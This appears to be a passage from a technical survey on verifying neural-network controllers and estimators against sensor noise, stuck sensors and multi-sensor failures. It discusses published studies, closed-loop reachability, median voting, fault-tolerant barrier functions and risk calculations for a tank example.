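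Pal and colleagues left out the case with noise on all 510 numbers because it took too much computation. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace, likewise concluded that formal methods tools needed further development to scale. Pal and colleagues also argue that noise is unlikely to affect every input for a long period in an industrial plant. That argument is fair for hard failures, but ordinary measurement noise affects every sensor all the time.

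They also wanted to show that the predicted life falls steadily as the engine ages, so they fitted a straight line to the computed bounds. They say this guarantees a steady fall, but the line shows only the trend and doesn't rule out a rise between two time steps.

### Worst-case noise in a fuel-injection estimator

Testing with random noise can make a network look much safer than it is in the worst case. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, measured the difference for a virtual sensor, software that estimates a quantity from other measurements. Theirs uses a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another to estimate how much fuel an engine has injected. It has only 32 hidden neurons because it must fit in an engine controller.

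The perturbation set is a box whose widths are based on observed noise. Each reading in the series may be off by up to 1%, and the reading from the other sensor by up to 0.1%. The table shows the mean relative error over 1,000 test examples.

| Training method | No noise | Random noise | Attack | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| Standard, with randomly noisy examples | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
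| Provably robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

The attack searches for harmful noise in ten steps, so its figures are lower bounds on the worst case. The last column comes from a mixed-integer solver, which took 15 to 20 minutes to check all 1,000 examples for one network.

Under random noise, the standard network's error rises by about two percentage points. In the worst case it rises by 39. Random errors partly cancel, whereas the worst case gives every error the most harmful sign. Controller B shows the same effect. If each of its twelve readings has an independent random error between −0.05 and 0.05, the typical change in valve opening is

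$$0.12 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{12/3} = 0.012,$$

measured as a standard deviation. The worst case is $12 \times 0.12 \times 0.05 = 0.072$, six times as large. For $n$ equally weighted readings the ratio is $\sqrt{3n}$, so random tests become more misleading as the number of noisy inputs grows. A single failed sensor has no other errors to cancel its own. An engineer can try 100 evenly spaced values for each of twelve sensors in 1,200 runs, which is not a proof but would catch most single-failure problems.

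Provably robust training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, reduced the exact worst-case error from 45.63% to 16.51% but raised the error without noise from 6.61% to 10.78%. Wong and colleagues then trained another network to be robust only for large injections, which matter more in this engine. For large injections, its error was 3% without noise and at most 10.69% with it, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for the standard network.

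These guarantees are averages over the test examples, so a single estimate can be off by much more than 16.51%. For the smallest fifth of injection quantities, even the robust network's worst-case error averaged 34.52%. The proofs cover only the 1,000 test examples, not the readings a car will produce on the road.

Wong and colleagues didn't test what happens when one sensor fails and the other stays exact. The robust network may handle that better than the standard one, or it may have learned to rely more on a single sensor, as controller A does.

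### A parking controller with noisy lidar

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tested a controller that learned by trial and error in a driving simulator. It sets the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear. Its inputs include 61 lidar rays, and it receives five successive frames that cover one second.

They chose three moments from successful parking runs, each with other vehicles close by. For each moment they defined two dangerous actions, such as turning hard left with the throttle at 0.9 or more. They used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to check whether the controller would take them. Without noise, the controller took none of the six actions.

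Bellotti and colleagues fixed all the inputs at particular values in each query, so running the network on those values would have given the same answer. The queries therefore do not prove robustness, and Bellotti and colleagues leave checks over ranges of inputs to future work.

The noise tests generated and checked 1,000 inputs per setting. Gaussian noise added a random error to the lidar signal. Pixel noise replaced some of the readings with other values within the normal range, which the paper compares to a permanently failed pixel or interference from raindrops. Pixel noise therefore resembles a k-of-n set, but it samples the possible failures instead of covering them all.

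Gaussian noise caused dangerous actions more often, in up to 11% of the samples in the hard-left test. But the noise was often large. In that test, its standard deviation reached more than 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study therefore mostly compared large errors in all rays with large errors in some of them, and it provides little evidence about small errors in all rays.

In most tests, dangerous actions became more common as the noise increased, then less common. In the hard-left test, they peaked at a noise intensity of 0.6 for Gaussian noise and an attack ratio of 0.4 for pixel noise. At higher levels, the car often stayed still, which would give the system time to hand control back to the driver. Bellotti and colleagues think that heavy penalties for collisions during training taught it to move only when the situation looked safe.

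The sampled rate fell because most very noisy inputs made the car stop, though some harmful combinations may have remained. A proof over a set can't improve this way, because letting more rays change never removes a counterexample.

Samples can also miss rare failures. If 1,000 independent samples contain no dangerous action, the true rate of dangerous actions under that kind of noise could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the controller fails only when three particular rays are wrong together, a test of 1,000 random triples from the 35,990 possible has less than a 3% chance of including the bad one.

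The results also depend on how danger is defined. Bellotti and colleagues set the thresholds by trial in the simulator, and under them a hard left turn with the throttle at 0.89 would have counted as safe.

### One failed sensor in simulated robots

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested a perturbation much closer to a hard failure. They trained controllers for five simulated robots with four learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times. They then fixed the output of the first sensor in the list at either 0 or 5 and, in separate tests, added Gaussian noise to it. For comparison, they built a controller that moves the joints in a fixed rhythm and uses no sensors.

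Soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the learning algorithms, produced the best controllers on most tasks when the sensor worked, but their performance dropped quickly with noise or a sensor failure. Controllers trained with two other algorithms, PPO and ARS, were the most robust of the learned controllers but still got worse. Sensor errors did not affect the fixed-rhythm controller, though random pushes did.

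Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC with Gaussian noise of 0.2 on the sensor they would later disturb. Sensor noise then did less harm because the controller had learned to ignore that sensor. The robots evidently didn't need it, since the fixed-rhythm controller performed reasonably well without it. The SAC controllers trained without this noise had become sensitive to a reading that gave them almost no useful information.

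A linear controller shows why training with noise can have this effect. If a sensor has weight $w$ and training adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its reading, the expected squared error rises by

$$w^2 \sigma^2.$$

Training can remove this cost by reducing $w$ to zero, and it loses nothing if the sensor is useless. A useful sensor is different. Suppose controller A's main sensor has a best weight of 0.6 without noise, and its healthy readings vary independently of the others with a standard deviation of 0.5. Training with noise of 0.2 then reduces the weight only to

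$$0.6 \times \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.52.$$

A hard failure could still change the valve opening by 0.52, when the limit was 0.2. The SAC result is therefore weak evidence that training with noise protects a controller when a sensor it needs fails.

The study also tested only one sensor and two stuck values, so a controller that survived both could still fail at another value or with another broken sensor. It measured how well the robots moved but did not verify their safety. In a separate test without sensor failures, both controllers moved a four-legged robot more slowly in reality than in simulation. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the real robot, and the fixed-rhythm controller's fell from 0.55 to 0.36.

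### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has added tests and benchmarks, but apparently not the missing comparison. *Quantifying Robustness* (2025) introduces a benchmark for networks that forecast the behaviour of machines and other physical systems. It simulates sensor drift, noise and irregular sampling, and gives each network a standard robustness score. The benchmark provides no proofs and does not cover networks that choose actions.

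In the 2026 verification contest, the closest benchmark to partial sensor failure was still the component-life estimator from Collins Aerospace. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes it with the same settings. These would allow a useful comparison between changing 2 inputs by 40% and changing 16 by 5%, because neither set of possible perturbations contains the other. However, the contest is designed to compare verifiers rather than kinds of perturbation.

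Ladner and colleagues describe controller benchmarks in the contest that are based on a taxiing aircraft, a quadrotor and nine common control tasks. The benchmarks' specifications cover regions of possible system states, and none lets one sensor fail while the others keep their readings.

We found no study that verified the same controller against both small errors in every sensor and hard failures in any few sensors, though one may exist. The experiment would be easy to run. The nine control tasks have two to six state variables. With six inputs, covering every single and double failure takes 21 box queries for each nominal reading, plus one for small errors in every sensor. Choosing realistic failure values and deciding which actions are still acceptable would be harder.

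### Proofs for estimators, tests for controllers

The four main studies differ in what they disturbed and in how strong their evidence is.

| Study | Network | Errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Battery and engine estimators | Small noise in one input or all | Proofs, but no confirmed counterexamples |
| Wong and colleagues | Fuel-injection estimator | Small noise in both sensors | Exact worst case for 1,000 examples |
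| Bellotti and colleagues | Parking controller | Noise in the lidar signal, or replaced readings in some rays | 1,000 samples per test |
| Raffin and colleagues | Controllers for simulated robots | One sensor noisy or stuck | Simulation of the whole task |

The proofs all concern estimators with small errors. The evidence on large errors in controllers comes from samples and simulation. None of these studies demonstrates a trained controller that provably passes the box check and then fails when one sensor breaks, as controller A does. Such a failure is mathematically possible, and attacks on image classifiers show a similar gap in trained networks, but how often it happens in real controllers is unknown.

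Across the studies, the harm depended heavily on which input was wrong. The battery estimate depended mostly on the latest value, and SAC relied on a sensor it did not need. A good result for one hand-picked sensor is therefore weak evidence about the others, and an engineer who wants to claim that a controller tolerates the failure of any one sensor has to check every sensor.

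## Sensor failures that last while the controller runs

Checking every sensor covers only one decision by the controller. A thermometer that breaks usually stays broken, so the controller receives another wrong reading at the next step, after the tank has responded to the controller's previous action. Small errors in these actions can add up until the tank leaves its safe range, or feedback can correct them.

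### One thermometer, step by step

Take a simpler tank with one thermometer. Let $x_t$ be the temperature's distance from its target at step $t$ and $e_t$ the sensor error, so the reading is $x_t + e_t$. The controller changes the temperature by $-K$ times the reading, which gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - K(x_t + e_t) = (1-K)\,x_t - K e_t.$$

A weak controller has $K = 0.5$ and a strong one has $K = 1.5$. Without sensor errors, both halve the distance from the target at every step, though the strong one overshoots each time. The tank starts on target and is safe while it stays within 0.2 of the target.

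| Sensor error | $K$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.075 | −0.088 | −0.094 | −0.097 | −0.100 |
| 0.1, then −0.1, and so on | 0.5 | −0.050 | 0.025 | −0.038 | 0.031 | −0.034 | ±0.033 |
| Always 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.150 | −0.075 | −0.113 | −0.094 | −0.103 | −0.100 |
| 0.1, then −0.1, and so on | 1.5 | −0.150 | 0.225 | −0.263 | 0.281 | −0.291 | ±0.300 |
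| Reading stuck at 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.100 | −0.150 | −0.200 | −0.250 | Keeps falling |

With a constant bias, both controllers bring the reading to zero, which leaves the true temperature 0.1 too low. The alternating error partly cancels itself under the weak controller but adds to every overshoot under the strong one, which makes the tank unsafe by step 2.

The stuck thermometer does the most harm in the long run. Its reading never changes, so the controller keeps cooling by 0.05 per step and the tank is too cold by step 5. By then the reading is 0.1 and the true value is −0.25, so the sensor error has grown from 0.1 to 0.35. A limit on the error at the moment of failure therefore doesn't limit a stuck sensor's later error. Heat exchange with the surroundings can slow the cooling. If it removes a tenth of the tank's deviation at each step, the tank settles at −0.5, which is still unsafe.

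A check of a single decision at the target would miss all this. An error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.05 under the weak controller and 0.15 under the strong one, so both would pass if the limit were 0.2. A large error can also do little harm if it affects only one reading. An error of 0.3 for one step moves the tank by 0.15 under the weak controller, and feedback then halves that deviation at every step.

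The worst sequence of errors depends on how the loop responds. In this example, an error made $j$ steps before the latest one affects the current temperature with weight $-K(1-K)^j$. A constant error is worst when $K = 0.5$, because the weights all have the same sign, while an error that alternates in sign is worst when $K = 1.5$, because the weights also alternate in sign.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, used the same rule to attack a network that balances a pole on a simulated cart. At each step they added an error of up to 0.07 degrees to the measured angle of the pole. Random errors moved the pole by at most about 0.07 degrees in a million steps. Errors of the same size, with signs timed to the control loop's resonance, moved it by about 0.44 degrees. Long random simulations can therefore miss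 error sequences that move the pole much further.

They also show how to prove a limit on the readings that holds indefinitely. The engineer proposes a range for the readings, and an ordinary verifier bounds the network's actions over that range. A model of the physics then bounds the readings that those actions and the sensor errors could produce. If all of these readings fall inside the proposed range, the readings never leave it. In one comparison, this method tolerated errors 5.3 times as large as those tolerated by a traditional method that uses only a limit on the network's slope. The new method needs a linear model of the plant and a bound on that model's error.

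### Adding sensor error to a closed-loop check

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. The tool starts with a set of states, bounds the controller's actions, applies the physics and repeats. With sensor error, each step becomes

$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t,\ \pi(x_t + e_t)).$$

Standard benchmarks often leave out the sensor error $e_t$. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 closed-loop problems. The general set-up gives the network the plant's true state. In the cruise-control problem, for example, the car ahead brakes and the tool must prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The proof covers a range of starting positions and speeds, but the network always receives the correct distance.

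An engineer who models sensor error must decide how it can change over time. An error that can change at every step is a new unknown $e_t$ each time. A constant bias is one extra state that obeys $e_{t+1} = e_t$, and a steady drift at rate $r$ obeys $e_{t+1} = e_t + r$. For a stuck sensor, the extra state is the stuck value, which the network receives instead of the true reading.

Whether the sensor error is fresh at every step or constant can reverse the result. With the strong controller, fresh errors of up to 0.1 can move the tank 0.3 from its target, so the controller fails. A constant bias of up to 0.1 never moves the tank by more than 0.15, so the controller passes. A proof for fresh errors also covers constant ones, but a counterexample may depend on an error that changes sign at every step, which a biased thermometer can't produce.

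The tool must also track that the bias is the same at every step. Plain intervals discard this information, so they give 0.3 even for a constant bias, but star sets can keep it.

The same choice applies to which sensor fails. If one of twelve sensors fails for the whole run, twelve separate analyses cover every case. If a different sensor can fail at each step, the analysis must allow all twelve cases at every step, which leads to a larger set of reachable states and a harder proof.

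In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) let the error take a new worst-case value at every moment. They use a grid of states and work backwards from the failure states to find every starting state from which some sequence of errors leads to failure.

Their first case is a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers it. They used test images to set limits on the network's errors, then proved that the aircraft, starting on the centreline, stays on the runway for 20 seconds. The proof holds for limits that cover 99.68% of the observed errors, so about one error in 300 exceeded them. With limits that covered 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but other settings of the steering formula were safe. With one unsafe setting,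 the controller reacted too strongly to the estimated position and overcorrected, much like the strong controller above.

In the second case, a lunar rover's position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. Lin and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the actions of the rover's neural network controller, then calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark. They also analysed the conventional controller that the network imitates, and their method found many unsafe states that 10,000 random runs from each starting state missed.

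In a simpler rover test, the region that NNV 2.0, a common verification tool, classed as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region found by the grid-based method. The grid gives the method this advantage, but it is also the main obstacle to wider use. The rover's grid had four dimensions, including time, with 100 points in each. Twelve dimensions at that resolution would need $10^{24}$ points.

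### The least noise that causes an accident

Reachability analysis starts with a given limit on the sensor error. Another method finds the limit by searching for the smallest sensor noise that can lead to a violation. It works for controllers that choose from a short list of actions.

From a given starting state, the method builds a tree of possible action sequences. For each action the controller would not normally take, it queries a verifier repeatedly to find the smallest L-infinity box around the true reading in which some reading triggers that action. A branch's noise is the largest error it needs at any single step, and the method always extends the branch with the least noise. The first branch to reach an unsafe state therefore needs the least noise of any sequence that does so from that start, within the length limit and the precision of the queries.

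The developers tested it on a balancing pole, a lunar lander, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and two aircraft in formation. In summary, they report finding violations with noise under 1% of each variable's range. That matches their 0.63% for ACAS Xu, but their detailed results give 7.1% for formation flight, and the pole cases used in a comparison needed 1.6%.

Some of the ACAS Xu tests allowed errors in only one input, which is close to having a single faulty sensor. When only the bearing to the other aircraft could be wrong, an error of about five degrees, or 1.38% of its range, was enough to cause a collision. Errors in either of the other two inputs alone had to be larger. The controller tolerated roughly twice as much noise in its most sensitive input alone as it did in all inputs at once.

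None of the violations the study found with the least noise came from a single wrong reading. For ACAS Xu and formation flight, most of these violations needed noise in more than three-quarters of the steps. A single hard failure could still be harmful, because the search was for the smallest errors and a hard failure can be far larger.

The pole tests also show that a weak attack can make a controller seem much more robust than it is. Two published attacks needed noise of 13.2% and 14.7% to succeed, eight or nine times the true minimum. A third, which trains a second network to choose the errors, succeeded at 1.65%.

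The method lets the noise change at every step, so a constant bias would have to be at least as large to cause the same violation. The searches on the pole covered only 15 steps. When the developers replayed the formation-flight errors on a controller with continuous actions, the aircraft came close but never collided.

### When the sensor is wrong more often

A worn sensor may make errors more often without making larger ones. For example, a sensor that detects an obstacle 95% of the time in the model might manage only 85% after a year of use. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, study such changes with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the controller receives uncertain observations with known probabilities. They calculate how far those probabilities can change before the controller's expected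 performance falls below a chosen threshold.

They solve two variants. In the sticky variant, the change depends only on the state and the action and stays fixed for the whole run, as with a sensor that has lost its calibration. In the non-sticky variant, it can also depend on everything that has happened so far. Binary search finds the largest tolerable change in both variants, because permitting a larger change never improves the worst-case performance.

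A fixed (sticky) fault is harder to analyse than a changing (non-sticky) one. The algorithm for fixed faults can take exponential time, while the one for changing faults takes polynomial time. This is because a fixed fault must use the same probabilities whenever the same situation recurs, so the worst case can't be found separately for each state of the controller's memory, as it can for a changing fault.

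The non-sticky variant includes every fixed fault, so the change it tolerates is never larger than the change the sticky variant tolerates. An engineer can compute the non-sticky result first and run the slower sticky analysis only if that result is too small. Kraske and colleagues report results on problems with tens of thousands of states, but their method applies to controllers written as a finite set of memory states, not to neural networks directly. Expected performance is an average, so a controller can meet the threshold even though some runs fail.

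### Controllers designed for failed sensors

Engineers can design a controller to handle sensor failures, instead of testing how much failure an existing one can withstand. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a barrier function $b$, which is at least zero inside a safe set of states and negative outside. The controller may let $b$ decrease while the robot is well inside the set, but must stop the decrease as the robot nears the edge. Here a neural network represents $b$, and an optimiser chooses the action.

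The engineer lists the possible fault patterns, each of which is a group of sensors that may give any reading. The controller has the list but doesn't know which pattern has occurred. For each pattern it runs a Kalman filter, which estimates the robot's state from a motion model and the sensors outside that pattern. The safety condition at estimate $i$ gives a set $\Omega_i$ of acceptable actions, with an allowance for estimation error. The controller then looks for an action that satisfies every condition:

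$$u \in \Omega_1 \cap \Omega_2 \cap \dots \cap \Omega_m.$$

Such an action is safe whichever pattern has occurred, but sometimes none exists because a faulty sensor has made some of the estimates very inaccurate. The controller then compares estimates in pairs. If those for patterns $i$ and $j$ disagree, it compares both with the estimate from a third filter that ignores the sensors in either pattern, and drops whichever is too far from it. If pattern $i$ is the real one, its own filter and the third filter both use only healthy sensors, so their estimates should be close and the controller should keep pattern $i$.

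The number of filters grows quickly when more sensors can fail. With twelve possible single failures, the controller needs 12 filters for the failure patterns and 66 for the pairs of patterns. If any two sensors can fail, it needs 66 for the patterns and 2,145 for the pairs.

In simulation, a mobile robot using the method avoided a pedestrian despite one spoofed position reading, while a robot with an ordinary neural barrier function hit the pedestrian. A spacecraft using the method also kept a safe distance from another spacecraft as it approached, while the ordinary version did not. Each test had only two fault patterns. The formal guarantee also assumes that training removed every violation on a grid of states whose spacing shrinks to zero, but the grids in the tests had spacings of 0.125 and 1. The simulations support the method but don't prove that these barrier functions are safe everywhere.

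A different kind of sensor can provide the check. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, compare a drone's lidar scan with the scan expected from a map at each estimated position. They discard estimates that don't match and can also remove a sector of the scan that an attacker has altered. The method needs an accurate map and assumes the attack affects only about eight degrees of the scan, so it wouldn't cover a lidar that fails completely.

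### Medians and their breakdown point

Voting is a simpler defence when several sensors measure the same thing. If two thermometers read 0.50 and 0.51 and a third fails to 0, their mean is 0.34 but their median is 0.50. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of its inputs that must be wrong for its error to become arbitrarily large. One bad input is enough for a mean, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the number of inputs grows, while a median's is about one half.

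More exactly, suppose $q$ of $M$ readings are wrong. If

$$2q < M,$$

the median lies between the lowest and highest good readings, whatever the wrong ones are. With four readings and two failures this no longer holds, because the median averages the two middle readings and one of them may be wrong.

A median can therefore turn a hard failure into a small error. If three thermometers are each accurate to 0.02 and one fails, the median is still within 0.02 of the true temperature. An engineer who triples every sensor and puts a median in front of the network can then use an L-infinity proof with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ to cover one hard failure in every group of three. The tank would need 36 sensors instead of twelve, and the median would still be unreliable if a common cause disabled two sensors in a group.

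*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) applied a median to repeated predictions over time. At regular intervals, the network controlling a simulated robot arm uses recent camera frames to predict a short sequence of actions. The sequences overlap, so most actions are predicted seven or eight times, and the robot normally carries out a weighted mean of those predictions. The table shows how often the arm put a can in a bin when some of its camera frames were blank.

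| Queries with blank frames | Success with the mean | Success with the median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two in every seven | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Three in every seven | 0.12 | 0.185 |
| Four in every seven | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The median recovered about a third of the loss when two of the seven queries were blank and very little when three were. Jiang explains that a network without a picture often predicts a wrong action that still falls within the range of the good predictions, so the median can't reject it. Separate tests with deliberately altered images confirmed the bound: in 53,704 time steps with fewer than half the predictions corrupted, the median never left the range of the good predictions, while the mean left it in 81% to 93% of them.

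A frozen camera reduced success by at most 0.08, far less than blank frames did. But it froze only for a short burst of queries, and the scene probably changed little in that time, so the old picture was still nearly right. A permanent freeze could be much worse because, as with the stuck thermometer, the error grows as the plant's state changes.

A median over time also can't repair a lasting fault in the only camera, because every prediction then depends on the same bad pictures. Repeated readings from one sensor help with brief faults, but handling a lasting fault requires other sensors. Jiang proves that if a fault shifts all the predictions equally, the median shifts by the same amount, and no comparison among the predictions can detect it. A misleading pattern fixed in the scene had nearly this effect, and the mean and median each succeeded only 19% of the time.

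### When no controller can be safe

Other sensors help only if they distinguish the situations that need different actions. Rohloff's *Bounded Sensor Failure Tolerant Supervisory Control* gives a small example in which the required controller cannot exist. The controller can permit or block one action. One sensor detects an event $\gamma$ and another detects an event $\lambda$. Either sensor may fail at the start without warning, and a failed sensor sends no signal.

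The example works if the action must be possible after $\lambda$ and blocked after $\gamma$. If $\lambda$ occurs but its sensor is dead, the controller receives no signal and should permit the action. If $\gamma$ occurs but its sensor is dead, the controller again receives no signal but should block the action. It can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't act correctly in both. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the choice would be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

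Either sensor alone would be enough if the controller knew which one was working. It would block the action until a signal arrived if it had only the $\lambda$ sensor, and permit the action until a signal arrived if it had only the $\gamma$ sensor. But one controller has to handle all the failures without knowing which has happened, so it isn't enough to show that, for each possible failure, some controller could manage with the remaining sensors.

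Rohloff's general condition applies to whole histories. If two histories can produce the same observations, but an action is required after one and forbidden after the other, no controller can meet the specification. More memory, a larger network or different training would not help, because the controller has the same information in both cases.

In the earlier example, one false reading in each tank made the hot one and the cold one look identical. With up to $k$ failed sensors in each state, two states that differ in $2k$ or fewer sensors can look identical, so states that need incompatible actions must differ in at least $2k+1$ sensors. That many is also enough to tell the two states apart, because more than half of those sensors always report the true state. The table compares this redundancy requirement with two easier cases.

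| What the controller faces | Sensors that must distinguish the states | For one failure | For two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows which sensors have failed | $k+1$ | 2 | 3 |
| A failed sensor can miss an event but never invent one | $k+1$ | 2 | 3 |
| A failed sensor can report anything, without warning | $2k+1$ | 3 | 5 |

Rohloff's example belongs in the second row, so a second $\lambda$ sensor would solve the problem. If only one sensor can fail, at least one of the two would still report $\lambda$, and the controller could wait for a signal from either before permitting the action. For sensors with ordinary noise of up to $\varepsilon$, a sensor counts towards the total only if its true values in the two states differ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

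When sensors share equipment, a single fault can affect several of them. Zhang, Niu and colleagues assume that the robot's state is still detectable after removing the sensors in any two fault patterns, meaning that anything the remaining sensors can't reveal dies away by itself. If any one of the tank's three power supplies can fail and leave its four sensors reporting arbitrary values, removing two supplies leaves four sensors, so the four on each supply must be enough to keep the tank's state detectable. Putting all the thermometers on one supply and all the flow meters on another would break this rule, however many sensors the tank had.

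If adding sensors is impractical, the engineer can look for an action that is safe in both states, such as shutting off the heat source, and have the controller take that action whenever it can't tell the states apart. If the plant can wait for the result, the controller could also move the valve slightly and check whether the flow reading changes, because a stuck meter's reading won't.

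## What each result says about deployment risk

Having enough sensors to tell dangerous states apart makes a safe controller possible, but the plant's owner also wants to know how likely the controller is to fail. A verifier alone can't determine that probability, because it checks how the controller acts over a set of readings, and the risk also depends on how often the plant produces readings outside that set.

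### What follows from each verdict

| Result | What the engineer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the box | The action is acceptable whenever every error is at most $\varepsilon$ | Any larger error, even in one sensor |
| Fails the box | Some combination of small errors breaks the property | How likely that combination is |
| Passes k-of-n | No failure of up to $k$ sensors breaks the property | Failures of more than $k$ sensors, and noise unless the set includes it |
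| Fails k-of-n | A known group of failed sensors breaks the property at some readings | How often that group fails with such readings |

Controllers A and B get opposite verdicts from the two checks, which shows how misleading one verdict can be. All the failure rates in this section are invented for illustration. Suppose each sensor fails independently in 1 mission out of 10,000 and sticks at a random value between −1 and 1, while the healthy sensors stay exact. A exceeds its limit if its main sensor is off by more than $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$, which happens in two thirds of that sensor's failures, or if its second sensor is off by more than 0.67, which happens in one third. A therefore exceeds its limit in about 1 mission in 10,000.

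B leaves its limits in about 2 missions in 100 million, because this takes at least two sensor failures and only about 3% of random pairs add up to a large enough error. A passed the box check at 0.15 but is more than 5,000 times as likely to leave its limits. B's failed check still points to a real weakness, since an error of 0.14 in every sensor would push it past its limits, but A can withstand only slightly more, up to a shared error of 0.154.

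### Adding a probability to a proof

If a proof covers the set $X$, then

$$P(\text{unacceptable action}) \le P(x \notin X).$$

The verifier justifies the inequality, and sensor records supply the probability on the right.

B's proof for one hard failure covers every case in which at most one sensor fails and the others stay within 0.05 of their true values. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more sensors fail during a mission is about

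$$\binom{12}{2}(10^{-4})^2 = 6.6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This is an upper limit on the risk from sensor failures, since many readings outside a verified set do no harm. The true risk depends on what dead sensors output. If they stick at random values, about 3% of pairs break B's limit, but if they always drop to −1, every pair does.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer has proved the property at every operating point the mission passes through. A proof at one nominal reading supports the figure only while the plant stays at that reading.

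### Failures with a shared cause

Sensor failures are rarely completely independent. Suppose 5% of each sensor's failures come from an event that disables all twelve, such as a lost power supply. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. Each sensor still fails in 1 mission out of 10,000, but that rate now includes both independent and shared failures.

| Event | Calculation | Probability per mission |
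|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sensor fails | $12 \times 0.95 \times 10^{-4}$ | about 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Two or more fail independently | $66 \times (0.95 \times 10^{-4})^2$ | about 6 in 10 million |
| The shared cause disables all twelve | $0.05 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5 in a million |

B's proof covers the first row. The other two rows add up to 5.6 in a million, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the shared cause. Proving that a better controller tolerates any two failures would therefore lower the uncovered probability only from 5.6 to 5.0 in a million. Giving some of the sensors a separate power supply might lower it far more. With these failure rates, the shared cause becomes the larger of the two uncovered risks once it accounts for about 0.7% of failures.

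The risk depends on how the sensors share equipment. If the tank has three supplies with four sensors on each, and 5% of each sensor's failures come from its supply, then each supply fails in 5 missions out of a million. The probability that at least one of the three fails is about 15 in a million. Each supply failure now disables fewer sensors, but B can't tolerate losing four, so its uncovered risk goes up.

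The beta factor is usually the least reliable number in such a calculation, because shared failures are too rare to count in a small plant's records. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that uncovered failures occur in no more than 5.6 missions per million, an engineer would need about 540,000 missions without one. In practice, engineers have to estimate the beta factor from similar equipment elsewhere and from an inspection of what the sensors share. Repeating the calculation with beta factors of 1% and 10% would show whether the decision to deploy changes.

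### Independent noise and shared bias

B's failure on the box at 0.15 could be harmless or serious, depending on where the errors come from. Suppose every reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors in any two sensors have correlation $\rho$. The valve opening then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_f = 0.12 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{12 + 132\rho}.$$

| Correlation between sensors | Standard deviation of the opening | Standard deviations needed to reach 0.2 | Chance of leaving the limits |
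|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 9.6 | below 1 in $10^{21}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 6.6 | about 3 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 3.8 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 2.8 | about 1 in 180 |

The first probability is not reliable as a literal estimate, because real noise doesn't follow a Gaussian curve that far out and some other fault will almost certainly happen first. It does show that independent noise is not what makes B dangerous. However, one badly adjusted calibration instrument could give all twelve sensors a shared bias of 0.14, which would change the opening by 0.202.

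Noise matters more once a sensor has failed. A sensor stuck at the end of its range uses up 0.12 of the permitted 0.2, which leaves 0.08, or only 4.0 standard deviations, for the noise in the other eleven. The noise has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding that limit at each decision, but if the controller decides once a second, the chance of this happening at least once in an hour is about 10%.

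This doesn't contradict B's proof, which assumes noise of at most 0.05. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 exceeds that limit in about a third of readings. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the remaining margin would be ten standard deviations and the problem would almost disappear. The noise limit in a single-failure proof therefore needs as much evidence as the failure rate does.

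One rule of thumb sets $\varepsilon$ to two standard deviations of the sensor noise. Here that gives $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which B passes with a worst change of 0.144. A Gaussian error stays within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, so the rule seems to cover nearly everything. But the box requires all twelve errors to be that small at once, and for independent errors the chance of that is

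$$0.954^{12} \approx 0.57.$$

At any moment, then, there is a 43% chance that at least one sensor's error is larger than the proof allows. To cover all twelve sensors 95% of the time, the proof would have to allow errors of up to about 2.9 standard deviations. An hour of decisions, at one per second, involves 43,200 readings, and covering them all with 95% confidence would require about 4.9 standard deviations.

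That last box has $\varepsilon = 0.24$, and B fails verification on it, although independent noise almost never harms B when all its sensors work. The two-sigma rule therefore estimates coverage poorly, and widening the box to improve coverage can make the controller fail verification because of readings that will practically never occur.

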